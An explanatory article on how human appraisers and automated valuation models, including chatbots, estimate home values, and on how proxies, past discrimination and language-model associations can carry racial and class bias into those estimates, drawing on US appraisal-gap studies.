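# Do AI property valuations carry over the social biases of home appraisal?

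## How homes are valued, by people and by software

Valuing a home means estimating what it would sell for. Banks use these estimates to decide how much to lend, tax authorities to set property taxes, and sellers to choose an asking price. People long made the estimates by inspecting homes and using their judgement, but software now makes a growing share of them. Brown and Engler (2023), in *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models*, a Brookings Institution policy report, cite anecdotes and statistical studies that point to a high degree of racial bias in valuations by people. Software learns from prices, photographs and descriptions produced by people, so its valuations may have the same bias.

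All of these estimates are meant to give a property's market value, the price it would probably fetch in an open sale between unrelated parties. Much of US home lending uses the definition from Fannie Mae, which, like Freddie Mac, is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Together the two buy about two-thirds of US mortgage debt, according to Brown and Engler. Fannie Mae's *Definition of Market Value* (2025) describes a fair sale as one in which buyer and seller are typically motivated and well informed, the home has had a reasonable time on the market, the buyer pays in cash or on comparable terms, and no special financing or concession inflates the price. A sale price can therefore differ from market value, for example when the seller includes a car.

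An appraisal is an estimate of market value for a sale or a loan, usually made by a licensed person. An assessment is a public office's estimate of market value, used to set the property tax.

### How an appraiser reaches a figure

The usual method starts from comparable sales, meaning recent sales of similar nearby properties. Fannie Mae's *Comparable Sales* (2025) requires at least three closed sales, normally from the previous twelve months. They should resemble the home in site, room count, finished area, style and condition, and come from the same market area where possible, since homes there share its advantages and drawbacks. The appraiser has a good deal of latitude within those limits. A nine-month-old sale that needs one correction, for its date, may serve better than a one-month-old sale that needs several. If good matches are scarce, the appraiser may use sales from a competing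 neighbourhood and explain why.

No two homes match exactly, so the appraiser next adjusts each comparable's price for the ways it differs from the home being appraised. Fannie Mae's *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) requires each adjustment to reflect what buyers in that market pay. Its example of bad practice is an appraiser who uses a rule of thumb of $20 per square foot for extra floor area when market analysis indicates $100. If a comparable sold for $285,000 and is 150 square feet smaller than the home being appraised, adding $100 per square foot raises its price to $300,000, while adding $20 raises it to only $288,000.

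Appraisers also adjust for the date of each comparable sale. In an example from Fannie Mae, local prices ended a year 7% higher than they began. A comparable that went under contract when prices were up 5% gets an upward adjustment of 2%, and one that went under contract when they were up 8% gets a downward adjustment of 1%. Finally, the appraiser decides which adjusted prices deserve the most weight and settles on a value within their range.

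Every one of these steps involves judgement, including early ones such as drawing the neighbourhood boundary. An appraiser who draws it tightly around a poorer district will take comparables from inside it and reach a lower figure without mentioning who lives there. Fannie Mae tries to limit this judgement. Its *Neighborhood Section of the Appraisal Report* (2025) tells appraisers to consider factors such as land use, public transport, access to jobs, boarded-up buildings, flood zones and hazardous waste. It rules out considering the race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin or familial status of anyone who lives in the home, may live there, or lives nearby. Its *Unacceptable Appraisal Practices* (2024) also bans some wording that can judge the residents while seeming to describe the houses, including "pride of ownership", "good neighborhood" and any reference to crime.

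### What an automated valuation model does

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a property's market value from data, such as the software behind the estimates on property websites. US regulators define the term more narrowly. *Fast Facts* (2024), a summary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines an AVM as a computerized model that mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities use to value a borrower's main home.

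Brown and Engler trace statistical models of land value to at least 1922, their use on houses to the 1970s, and the spread of commercial products to the late 1980s. Past sale prices are the most important input, but the models also use ownership records, parcel boundaries, tax assessments, earlier mortgages and foreclosures, listing data and facts about the neighbourhood.

The traditional design is the hedonic model, which treats a home as a bundle of features and works out from past sales what each feature adds to the price. In its simplest form:

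estimated price = base amount + (rate per square foot × floor area) + (amount per bathroom × bathrooms) + … + amount for the location

A hedonic model adds up the value of a home's features, using the rates and amounts that best fit the sales in its data. Newer versions replace this sum with decision trees or neural networks, which let the value of one feature depend on the others, so a second bathroom can add more in one district than in another. Appraisal emulation models instead work from comparable sales, much as a person would. Index models adjust the home's own earlier price for changes in the market. A house that sold for $200,000 in an area where prices have since risen by half would be valued at $300,000. Most current automated valuation models are hedonic models with a correction for regional price trends, and some developers have begun to include photographs to rate a home's condition.

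An appraiser often knows the agreed sale price of a home under contract, while an AVM does not use it, and this difference affects any comparison between them. One appraiser's habits affect only the homes that person visits, whereas a skew in a widely used model recurs wherever its inputs look the same.

### Who relies on these estimates

Lenders have traditionally had to order an appraisal because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would rarely buy a mortgage without one, but that requirement has loosened. Under Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2026), the company's underwriting software can offer to skip the appraisal on a one-unit home priced below $1 million, generally if an earlier appraisal of the same property is on file. Fannie Mae then accepts the lender's own estimate of value. The trade magazine Independent Banker reported that the two companies' regulator raised the limit on purchase loans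 without an appraisal from 80% to 90% of the home's value in 2025.

In March 2026, 28% of the two companies' loans used such waivers, according to AEI Housing Center figures published by the Appraisal Institute (2026), the appraisers' professional body. The share had reached nearly 50% in the refinancing boom of 2021. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Purchase Volume Jumps 33% In Second Quarter* reports that 5.34 million Fannie Mae loans have used some alternative to a full appraisal since 2018. These figures count loans without an appraisal, but an AVM did not necessarily value all of them, since the lender may get its estimate elsewhere. Still, Working RE's *2026 Market Update* notes that waivers are concentrated among standardized, lower-risk loans, where automated models and existing data give lenders more confidence. Lenders rely more on AVMs for home equity loans, in which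 owners borrow against homes they already own, and often send no appraiser.

Tax offices also use AVMs to assess property. The public mostly encounters them online. Zillow, whose AVM produces the "Zestimate", reported an average of 198 million unique monthly visitors in 2022, and banks such as Chase also offer estimators. Brown and Engler describe two studies of the Zestimate's effect on prices in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. A working paper found that a 1% rise in the Zestimate led to a 0.733% rise in the asking price, and an unpublished study found a 0.15% rise in the sale price. Brown and Engler call this research inconclusive, but if the effect on sale prices is real, online estimates influence the prices they are meant to predict.

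By 2026 people were also asking chatbots what homes were worth. Chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions in words. A Realtor.com survey, reproduced in REI INK's *82% of Americans Use AI for Housing Market Information, Realtor.com® Survey Finds*, is often cited as the main evidence, but it covers all kinds of housing information and does not show how many people ask for a price. Reports from the trade give more direct evidence. Kearns (2026), in *How Brokers Are Pivoting Pricing Conversations Amid Rise in AI-Driven Valuations*, quotes brokers in Tucson, New York and Denver on clients who arrive with figures from the Zestimate, ChatGPT or Claude. Angelo (2026), in *A man let ChatGPT sell his home*, describes a Florida owner who sold his home with ChatGPT's help in five days, for $100,000 more than any agent had estimated. Fortune (2026) reported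 that a $50 million penthouse sale in New York nearly collapsed after the buyer asked ChatGPT whether the price was too high and it answered yes.

These are single cases, and sellers who did badly on a chatbot's advice are less likely to make the news, but they show that people use chatbot answers in real transactions. It is less clear what data those answers are based on. ChatGPT can connect to Zillow but lacks full access to the sales records that agents share through their listing services, according to American Banker's *What happens when you use ChatGPT to sell your home?*. With fewer sales records to draw on, ChatGPT may give more weight to what the user types or uploads.

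### Status cues, and which of them belong in the price

The material a user uploads and the photographs an appraiser takes can include status cues, which are features of the setting, background or presentation that suggest the wealth, class or race of the people connected with a property. Setting means the street and the neighbourhood. Background means whatever surrounds the home or appears behind it in a photograph. Presentation covers furniture, staging (furnishing a home for sale), family pictures, the quality of the photographs and the wording of the listing.

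Routine home valuations produce photographs of both the interior and the street. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Uniform Appraisal Dataset (UAD) 3.6 Job Aid* (2026) requires photographs of the street scene, the front of the dwelling, every kitchen and bathroom, and the main living areas. For some loans, a trained data collector visits instead, recording about 120 attributes and taking 40 to 60 photographs, by Fannie Mae's count. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's rules for those visits (2024) call for photographs of each bedroom from the doorway and from the opposite wall, the street in both directions, and the view out of the front door. The photographs are meant to show condition and location, but they will usually also show the bed, the pictures on the wall and the neighbours' cars.

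Some of these cues stay with the property after a sale, and buyers pay for them, but others leave with the seller and so cannot be part of the property's value.

| Group | Stays with the property | Leaves, or was never part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Street trees, upkeep of nearby buildings, access to jobs | Cars parked on the street that day |
| Background | A water view, a park behind the garden | A neighbour's patio furniture, the weather |
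| Presentation | Almost nothing | Furniture, staging, family pictures, camera quality, flattering adjectives |

A seller's piano may raise the price a buyer pays for a house, but unlike a quiet street, it doesn't come with the house. Appraisal practice already excludes the value of such goods when they are sold with the house. If a comparable's price included items that are not real estate, Fannie Mae has the appraiser subtract whatever they added to it.

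A well-staged home may sell for more, in which case a model that counted the staging would predict the sale price more accurately. But the definition of market value assumes a well-informed buyer, who would know that the furniture isn't included. A refinance or tax assessment involves no buyer, so adding value for the furniture is simply an error.

Furniture leaves with the seller, but it can still carry information about things that stay with the home. Homes with worn furniture may, for example, tend to have old boilers that appear in no record. The furniture is then a proxy, meaning a permitted input that carries information about something the model is not given, such as a home's condition or its owner's race. A discount for worn furniture might then be right on average but wrong for an owner with a shabby sofa and a new boiler. Inspecting the boiler would establish whether the discount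 is right for a particular home.

Fannie Mae bars appraisers from considering a neighbourhood's racial make-up, even though it remains after the sale and past buyers' prejudices may have affected prices there. So while a cue must stay with the property to count towards value, that is not always enough.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination that can occur in home valuation. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race, as when an appraiser marks a home down because its owners are Black. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that appears neutral, whether or not anyone intended the harm. A model could produce disparate impact if it undervalues homes in Black neighbourhoods for no good reason, even if it never receives anyone's race.

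### What an error costs

For example, a buyer might agree to pay $300,000 for a house, planning to borrow 80% ($240,000) and pay the other $60,000 from savings. The valuation comes back at $270,000, which is 10% below the sale price. This gap as a share of the sale price is called the percentage error. The lender applies the 80% to the lower figure and offers $216,000. The buyer must then find another $24,000 in cash (40% more than planned), renegotiate, or give up the house. A seller who accepts $270,000 receives $30,000 less, and the sale becomes a comparable for valuing neighbouring homes.

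An overvaluation of the same size does not undo this, because the lender would normally still have based the loan on the $300,000 price if the valuation had come back at $330,000. A model whose errors average out to zero can therefore still consistently harm people whose homes it undervalues. For an owner who still owes $150,000 and may borrow up to 80% of the home's value in total, the same undervaluation cuts the available credit from $90,000 to $66,000. High estimates can also be dangerous where there is no sale price to limit them, since an owner may borrow more than the sale of the home would repay.

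A high estimate hurts the owner when it is used to set property tax. If an office assesses a $150,000 home at $165,000 and a $900,000 home at $810,000, the first owner pays tax on 110% of the home's price and the second on 90%. Assessment is called regressive when it values cheap homes at a higher share of their sale price than expensive ones.

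## How signs of wealth or race can enter a model's estimate

A valuation model can learn something close to a rule that lowers a home's value because its neighbours are poor or Black. Few developers would write such a rule, but the model learns to price homes from past sales and uses whatever in the data correlates with price.

### From inputs to a price

A hedonic model gets the amount it assigns to each feature from a regression, which usually minimizes the sum of squared errors on past sales. Suppose homes near a golf course sold for $30,000 more than others of the same size and age. The regression will then add about $30,000 for being near the course, whether buyers paid more because they like golf or because those homes have better kitchens that no record mentions.

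The Cook County Assessor's Office, which values homes for property tax in and around Chicago, ran a separate linear regression for each township until 2017. In 2021 it moved to a single county-wide model made of decision trees. A decision tree sorts homes into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the home is larger than 1,500 square feet, and assigns each group a figure. A single tree gives only rough estimates, so the office's software, LightGBM, adds up the results of many. It starts from the average price. Suppose the first tree splits homes by size, and the larger ones sold for $40,000 more than the average and the smaller ones for $40,000 less. The software applies only a fraction of that correction, say a tenth, so the estimate for a larger home goes up by $4,000. It then fits the next tree to the remaining errors, and keeps adding trees until they no longer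 improve its estimates for a set of sales held back for testing.

The office also tried linear models, neural networks and several other methods, and found LightGBM the most accurate, though harder to explain than a linear regression. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, likewise report that tree-based models generally predict house prices better than linear ones. A tree model could also learn to discount old houses in one school district but not in the next, without that rule appearing anywhere in its code.

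The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025) lists square footage, age, school district, distance to transit, airport noise and flood risk among the county's inputs. Smith and colleagues note that the office also uses Census data about the area around each home. A model can therefore contain a good deal of information about the neighbours' circumstances even if race is not one of its inputs.

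Zillow has used a neural network to produce its Zestimate since June 2021, according to its *Building the Neural Zestimate*. The network is trained to reduce its error on past sales. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* gives a median error, as of November 2026, of 1.80% for homes on the market and 7.21% for other homes. For homes worth $300,000, half the estimates would be within $5,400 of the sale price for those on the market and within about $21,600 for the rest. Much of that difference probably comes from the asking price, which the model receives once a home goes on sale. If an agent has priced a home low because of who lives there, the estimate will tend to be low too.

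### What photographs and text add

An earlier version of the Zestimate also drew on photographs. UrbanTurf, a property news site, quoted its creator, Stan Humphries, as saying it could now understand a home's "quality and curb appeal".

A photograph must be converted into numbers before a model can use it in a valuation. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Real Estate Appraisal* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes two ways of doing this. One is to rate the picture, as in a 2018 system that used crowdsourced human judgements to sort rooms into eight levels of luxury. The other is to convert the picture into a vector, a long list of numbers that captures its content but that nobody can read directly. Luxury ratings bring the raters' ideas of wealth into the price quite openly. A vector may also let signs of wealth, such as an expensive car in the driveway, affect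 the price, but this is much harder to detect.

The system then has to combine the pictures, text and facts. In early fusion, one model receives all the numbers at once, so the effect of a picture can depend on the district. In late fusion, separate models make their own estimates, and the system takes a weighted average. If the estimate from the facts is $300,000 with a weight of 70%, and the estimate from the photographs is $260,000 with a weight of 30%, the result is $288,000, and it is easy to see that the photographs lowered the valuation by $12,000. Hybrid designs combine early and late fusion.

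Hossain, Das and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features*, built a house price model from 52,917 Australian sales and 264,255 listing photographs. A language model reads each listing and records the minutes to the nearest amenity, whether the home was recently renovated, whether it has luxury finishes, and how urgently the seller wants to sell. Its instructions also mention "prestige" and "ambiance", the kind of impression that Fannie Mae tries to keep out of appraisers' reports. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, converts each photograph into a vector. Further steps shorten the vectors and sort the photographs into indoor, outdoor, mixed and floor plan. LightGBM then estimates the price from all of this, 29 facts about the home and its area (including local incomes), and the average and spread of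 local sale prices.

| Inputs | Average error (scaled) |
|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.217 |
| Facts and listing text | 0.110 |
| Facts and photographs | 0.097 |
| Facts, text and photographs | 0.079 |

Text alone cut the error by about half, photographs by slightly more, and the two together by almost two thirds. Hossain and colleagues measure errors on a scaled version of price, so an error of 0.079 does not mean 7.9%. The true gain may be smaller than reported. They split the sales into training and test sets at random, so a test home may have had a near-identical neighbour in the training data. The facts-only score also exactly matches the one they list for a plain hedonic regression, which is odd because tree models usually do better. If the facts-only model were stronger, adding photographs would reduce the error by less.

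Street views look much less useful than listing photographs. *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (Tan, 2026) tested three small vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Each model received ten street views from areas of New York and Chicago and rated local house prices on a scale from 0 to 9.9. Their average errors ranged from 2.08 to 2.97 points, while using the median value of the five nearest areas gave an average error of about 0.2. Tan notes that the price data exaggerate this gap, because they cover whole ZIP codes and neighbouring areas often share the same value. The test cannot show whether street views help distinguish one block from the next. But where local sale prices are plentiful, they probably already reflect much of what a street view shows about an area's wealth.

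Someone who asks a chatbot for a price may not give it any comparable sales. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on descriptions of homes in King County (the Seattle area), Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. Their estimates were generally worst with the description alone and better with ten example sales of nearby or similar homes. In King County, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 18.6% with a mix of nearby and similar sales, and 13.9% with ten nearby sales and a market report, compared with 13.8% for LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning method. In Beijing its error was 41%, compared with LightGBM's 11%. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and current ones probably do better, but without comparable sales any language model has to rely on what it learned in training.

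### When a cue stands in for missing data

Signs of wealth or race can affect a model's estimate in three ways: they can stand in for missing data, past prices can already reflect discrimination, or a language model can apply associations from its training.

Missing data is the most ordinary way these signs can enter an estimate, since valuation models often have little information about a home's interior. The Cook County Assessor's Office explains in its notes on condominiums that its staff cannot enter buildings, so they have to get details of quality and amenities from listings and other outside sources. Zillow warns owners that the Zestimate leaves out unreported remodels. *The Architecture of Trust* (2025), a paper on property data, lists undocumented renovations and misleading descriptions of condition among the common errors.

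Suppose that renovated homes sell for $300,000 and others for $200,000, everywhere in a town. In a rich area 80% of the homes are renovated, and in a poor area 20%. The area itself makes no difference to the price. A model that receives only the area will do best by predicting the average for each:

rich area: 0.8 × $300,000 + 0.2 × $200,000 = $280,000

poor area: 0.2 × $300,000 + 0.8 × $200,000 = $220,000

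| | Error in the rich area | Error in the poor area |
|---|---|---|
| Renovated home, worth $300,000 | $20,000 too low | $80,000 too low |
| Other home, worth $200,000 | $80,000 too high | $20,000 too high |

Renovating a home in this town adds $100,000 to its price but doesn't change its estimate. The resulting errors cancel out within each area. In the poor area, for instance, the estimate is $80,000 too low for one home in five and $20,000 too high for the other four. But a lender offering 80% of the estimate would lend the owner of a renovated home $64,000 too little in the poor area and $16,000 too little in the rich one.

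The size of the effect follows a simple rule:

amount the model attaches to the cue = value of the missing feature × difference in how common it is

In this example, that is $100,000 × (0.8 − 0.2) = $60,000. If the shares of renovated homes were 55% and 45%, it would be only $10,000. A photograph can have the same effect as the area. If 80% of homes with a new car outside are renovated, and 20% of homes with an old car, a model that receives only the photograph may value a home $60,000 higher when the car is new.

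An audit that compares neighbourhoods would miss all of this, because both areas have the same average percentage error (about 2.7% too high) and the same average size of error ($32,000). A matched-input test, which gives a model two versions of a case that differ only in the cue under study, would show that switching the area changes the estimate by $60,000. It would not show whether that change is justified, since some locations in real towns are worth more. Auditors would need to find out which homes are renovated, at least for a sample, and compare the errors on renovated homes in the two areas. They could also add renovation to the model's inputs and see how much the area still changes the estimate. In this example, that amount would fall to zero.

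The model never had race as an input, so removing race would change nothing. Removing the area would change the estimates a great deal, but not all for the better. If the two areas have equal numbers of homes, the model would now value every home at $250,000. Renovated homes would be undervalued by $50,000 in both areas, which at least treats their owners alike. But homes in the poor area would be overvalued by $30,000 on average and those in the rich area undervalued by $30,000, so a property tax based on these estimates would be regressive. Smith and colleagues describe the same pattern in real assessments: when assessors have little data, their estimates move towards the local average, and owners of cheap homes tend to pay too much. A better remedy is to give the model data on which homes have been renovated.

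### When past prices already contain discrimination

Even with complete records, a model can reproduce racial bias in sale prices. If some buyers avoid a mostly Black neighbourhood, a house there might sell for $255,000 while an identical house sells for $300,000 in another neighbourhood with the same schools, transport and crime. A model trained on such sales will predict $255,000 for the first house, with a percentage error of zero. Its estimate may then limit how much the next buyer can borrow, which helps keep the price low.

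In the United States, this is partly a result of government policy. *Predicting the Past* (2025), a study of historical property records, describes how early assessors used charts of building features and construction costs until the federal government introduced racialised appraisal methods. Smith and colleagues point to the legacy of redlining (the denial of loans in minority neighbourhoods) and disinvestment, as well as to racial bias among today's buyers and sellers. The effects of past discrimination and present bias are hard to separate. If decades without investment left an area with worse parks and fewer shops, even unprejudiced buyers would pay less to live there, because of drawbacks that discrimination helped to create.

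Some models may learn from past appraisals instead of sales, for example where owners have refinanced but not sold. Such a model would copy the appraisers' habits, including any tendency to undervalue certain owners' homes. This bias is easier to catch than bias learned from sales, because the homes eventually sell and the estimates can then be checked against the prices.

A model's error is measured against sale prices, so no error statistic can reveal a discount in the prices themselves. Researchers can instead compare prices for similar homes in different neighbourhoods, but unrecorded differences in condition may look like prejudice. Hiding the seller's identity would make a cleaner test. Smith and colleagues raise the idea of such blinded sales as a remedy for bias against minority sellers. Blinded sales would also help to measure that bias, though they could not hide the neighbourhood.

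Removing race from a model's inputs does very little to keep it out of the estimate, because location and pictures carry much of the same information. *GeoAI in Social Science* (2024) describes a 2017 study in which Stanford researchers used the cars visible in 50 million Google Street View images to estimate who lived in 200 US cities. Their estimates had a correlation with the true figures of 0.77 to 0.87 for the shares of Asian, Black and white residents, and 0.82 for income, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. In *Perceiving exposure segregation with open urban imagery*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used street and satellite images to estimate how far income groups mix in 10,030 US communities, and reached a correlation of 0.77. High fences and barbed wire were associated with less mixing, and street trees with more. *GAIR* (2025), a paper on location-aware image models, includes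 racial make-up and household income among the ten measures it uses to test what such models can extract from street views.

A valuation model can reproduce the discount without inferring anyone's race, by associating certain cars and fences with lower prices.

Deleting race from a model's inputs can also make it harder to remove a racial discount from an estimate, because that requires knowing where the discount applies. Smith and colleagues note that assessors usually don't know owners' race and would have to infer it. They add that recent US court decisions have moved towards barring race as an explicit input, whatever the purpose.

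### When a language model brings its own associations

A language model's training text includes a lot of writing about homes and neighbourhoods. There, "marble" and "gated" may often appear near high prices, and "bars on the windows" near low ones. The model can use such associations to estimate the price of a home in a town whose sales records it was never given. Unlike the coefficients in a regression, these associations have not been fitted to local sales.

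Bieri, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCity3D*, showed how far such associations go with images. They rendered aerial views of US cities and ran them through SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They gave it no house prices. For each spot they measured how closely the views matched two phrases:

expensiveness score = match with "expensive property" ÷ (match with "expensive property" + match with "cheap property")

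They then compared the scores with the sale prices of 1,260 homes in seven cities, and found correlations from 0.28 to 0.67. SigLIP's learned associations with expensive-looking places were therefore right on the whole, but its scores would still be wrong for many individual homes.

Some of the associations concern race. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven language models to recommend ZIP codes to home buyers in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, changing only the buyer's stated race. In all four cities, some models recommended areas with more Black residents to Black buyers and areas with more white residents to white buyers. Others concern places and poverty. Tan cites an experiment in which adding the location to an unchanged street photograph lowered its ratings for wealth and beauty if the city was in Africa, and raised them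 if it was in Asia or North America. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024) reports that image models recognised the homes of richer families more accurately and gave those of poorer families offensive labels more often, and newer multimodal language models did the same.

These studies establish that the associations exist, but none measured how much they change a home's price. A matched-input test can measure that, and local sales can show whether the difference is justified. Suppose replacing a new car with an old one in the photograph lowers a chatbot's estimate by $20,000. If local sales show no such difference between homes in the same condition, the discount probably came from the model.

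Comparable sales in the prompt may weaken these associations. When Tan added a false record to the prompt, the models' answers usually moved towards it, whatever the image showed, so good comparables should pull an estimate towards the local market, though bad ones would pull it away. A model's price range may give users little warning that its estimate is unreliable. Geerts and colleagues asked for ranges that would contain the true price 90% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini's ranges for King County contained it only 35.5% of the time.

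If the user has stated their race, as the buyers in the ZIP code experiment did, deleting it helps somewhat. But the model keeps its learned associations, and an owner's name, a street name or a photograph can still trigger them. Removing the cue itself, for example by cropping the neighbour's car out of the picture, works better for that cue. Cropping out the whole street would also remove real information about the location.

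### Sale price as a disputed yardstick

A lender might object that a model is not biased if it predicts the market correctly. If prejudiced buyers will pay less for a home, its market value is lower. The lender needs to know that value because it would sell the home to recover an unpaid loan.

This is a serious defence of models that reproduce discrimination in past prices, but it does not justify errors caused by missing data. The renovated home in the poor area would sell for $300,000, so an estimate of $220,000 is wrong as a prediction of market price, even if the model is accurate on average. The argument also does not justify a language model marking a home down for something local buyers ignore.

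Even for past discrimination, the argument depends on sale price being a good measure of a home's worth, and Smith and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it is. Some sellers negotiate better than others. Racial bias and the effects of redlining can lower prices for reasons unrelated to the house. Only homes that sell have a sale price, so the data may underrepresent owners who stay for decades. Sale prices also depend partly on the appraisals and online estimates that come before them.

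How much this matters depends on what the estimate is used for. Smith and colleagues argue that property tax assessments should move closer to sale prices, even where prejudice has lowered those prices. Homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods have tended to be assessed too high relative to their sale prices, so their owners both sell for less and pay too much tax. An estimate that accurately predicted the sale price would at least end the overtaxation. But if the same owner applied for a home equity loan, an equally accurate estimate would result in a smaller loan because buyers' prejudice had lowered the home's price.

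## What records of human appraisals show

How much bias a valuation model can learn depends on how much bias is in the prices and appraisals it learns from. Researchers have studied millions of US appraisals and measured two gaps. Appraisals fall below the contract price, which the buyer and seller have already agreed, more often in Black and Latino neighbourhoods than in white ones. Homes in Black neighbourhoods also sell for less than similar homes elsewhere. Appraisers are directly responsible for the low appraisals, but they seem to cause only a small part of the gap in sale prices.

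### Appraisals below the contract price

Most purchase appraisals are at least as high as the contract price. *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024) covers 7.5 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2019. It was written by researchers at the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. About 63% of the appraisals were above the contract price, 29% matched it exactly and 8% were below it. Nearly all the appraisers had seen the contract price, which probably explains why so many appraisals matched it. Since a high appraisal rarely changes the loan, most studies count only those below the contract price.

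Freddie Mac (2021) compared how often low appraisals occurred in different census tracts (areas of around 5,000 people), using 12 million appraisals from 2015 to 2020. Low appraisals made up 7.4% of the total in majority-white tracts and 12.5% in majority-Black tracts. The figure for majority-Latino tracts was 15.4%, according to *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions* (Peter, 2022), testimony to Congress from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that disputes what the figures mean. The gap was larger where Black or Latino residents made up more of the population. A large portion of the appraisers who worked in both white and minority areas showed the gap, so it did not come from a few bad appraisers.

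In 2022, FHFA began publishing neighbourhood statistics from its Uniform Appraisal Dataset, a collection of the standard forms that appraisers fill in. FHFA's *Have Property Valuation Inequalities Diminished in Black and Hispanic/Latino Neighborhoods?* draws on 27.7 million purchase appraisals and shows much the same pattern as Freddie Mac's study. Gaps vary between cities. Goldstein and Kim (2025) found a large gap in Baltimore (*Evidence of Racial Bias in Home Appraisals in the Baltimore Metropolitan Area*), and WHYY reported a smaller one in Philadelphia (*Federal data show evidence of home appraisal bias in Philadelphia*).

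| Source | Place and period | White areas | Black areas | Latino areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freddie Mac | US, 2015–2020 | 7.4% | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| FHFA | US, 2013–2023 | 8.1% | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| Goldstein and Kim | Baltimore, 2022 | 7.3% | 13.3% | not given |
| WHYY | Philadelphia, 2020 | 7.1% | 9.4% | not given |

The Baltimore figures are for the typical tract, and "Black areas" are tracts where more than three quarters of residents are neither white nor Hispanic. In the surrounding suburbs, the corresponding figures were 10.3% and 19.0%.

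The neighbourhood data leave out many Black buyers because they omit loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which accepts small down payments and low credit scores. In Baltimore, 58.8% of Black borrowers used FHA loans in 2022, compared with 10.9% of white borrowers. Goldstein and Kim think the true gap may therefore be larger. They also note that there is little systematic research. The few studies they list include one from 2024 by Carr and Zonta for the National Association of Real Estate Brokers, a trade body for Black property professionals, on how estimated home values differ with a neighbourhood's racial make-up.

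### What other differences explain

A low appraisal may be correct, since buyers sometimes offer too much and part of an appraiser's job is to notice. Several studies have therefore tested how much of the gap remains after accounting for other differences between neighbourhoods.

Grodzicki and colleagues had the most detailed data. Before any adjustment, low appraisals were 5.4 percentage points more common in a tract that was half Black than in one with no Black residents. Adjusting for the home's features, the comparables, the local market, the neighbourhood's income and education, and each appraiser's general tendency to appraise low cut the gap by 64%, to 1.9 points. A low appraisal was still 23% more likely in the half-Black tract. The adjustment relies partly on the appraisers' own ratings of each home's condition, so if they rate homes in Black areas too harshly, the true gap is larger.

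Neighbourhoods also change in ways that no dataset records, such as a sudden rise in demand on a few streets. To account for this, Grodzicki and colleagues used the 1970 census, because a tract's Black population share in 1970 predicts its share today but should have little to do with last year's housing market. Using only the part of today's share that the 1970 figure predicts, they estimated that low appraisals were 1.1 percentage points, or 13%, more likely in a half-Black tract. This estimate is too high if areas that were Black in 1970 still differ in ways that appraisers take into account but buyers do not.

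The effect largely disappeared when appraisers had worked in the neighbourhood before, or when many appraisals had recently been done there. Years of experience elsewhere made no difference. Appraisers who lack information about a home seem to judge it by its neighbourhood instead, much as a model does when its data don't show which homes are renovated. Prejudice against Black neighbourhoods is a less likely explanation, because it would probably not fade so easily with local knowledge.

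Other analyses reached different figures. The 2022 Brookings study *How racial bias in appraisals affects the devaluation of homes* adjusted for the average characteristics of each tract and its homes. *Mind the Appraisal Gap* (2024), by Jackson, an economist at a federal bank regulator, compared tracts where minority groups together made up the majority with all other tracts, adjusting for local incomes and the share of FHA loans. Peter's testimony includes an AEI analysis of 4.9 million appraisals that also adjusts for local credit scores and the share of borrowers who buy alone.

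| Study | Extra low appraisals, unadjusted | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | about 6 points | 4.4 points |
| Grodzicki and colleagues | 5.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Jackson | more than 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Peter, Black tracts | 5.4 points | −0.3 points |
| Peter, Latino tracts | 7.8 points | 4.6 points |

AEI's explanation is that FHA borrowers, most of whom are first-time buyers, negotiate badly and pay too much. A low appraisal would then help them, and Peter cites research in which more than half of low appraisals led to a lower price. But the seller loses that money, and in a Black neighbourhood the seller may well be Black too. Freddie Mac also tested whether minority buyers overpay, and found that overpayment and differences in the comparables together explained only a modest part of the gap. AEI's own adjustments leave more than half of the Latino gap unexplained.

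Appraisers seem to respond to the neighbourhood more than to the buyer, whom they rarely meet. When Jackson compared buyers within the same tract, Black and Hispanic buyers were less likely than white buyers to get a low appraisal. The MReport, a mortgage trade publication, describes a later AEI study that found little or no difference by race within the same area. AEI takes this as evidence against racial bias, but a comparison within a Black neighbourhood cannot detect the effect of how appraisers see that neighbourhood, because it affects everyone buying there, including white buyers.

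Jackson's results also do not rule out that appraisers treat buyers differently by race or ethnicity. In a comparison across tracts, Black and Hispanic buyers in majority-minority areas were roughly one percentage point more likely to get a low appraisal than white buyers there. A low appraisal more than doubled the chance of the lender refusing the loan, and lenders were more likely to refuse Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants after a low appraisal. Jackson warns against treating any of these gaps as proof of discrimination.

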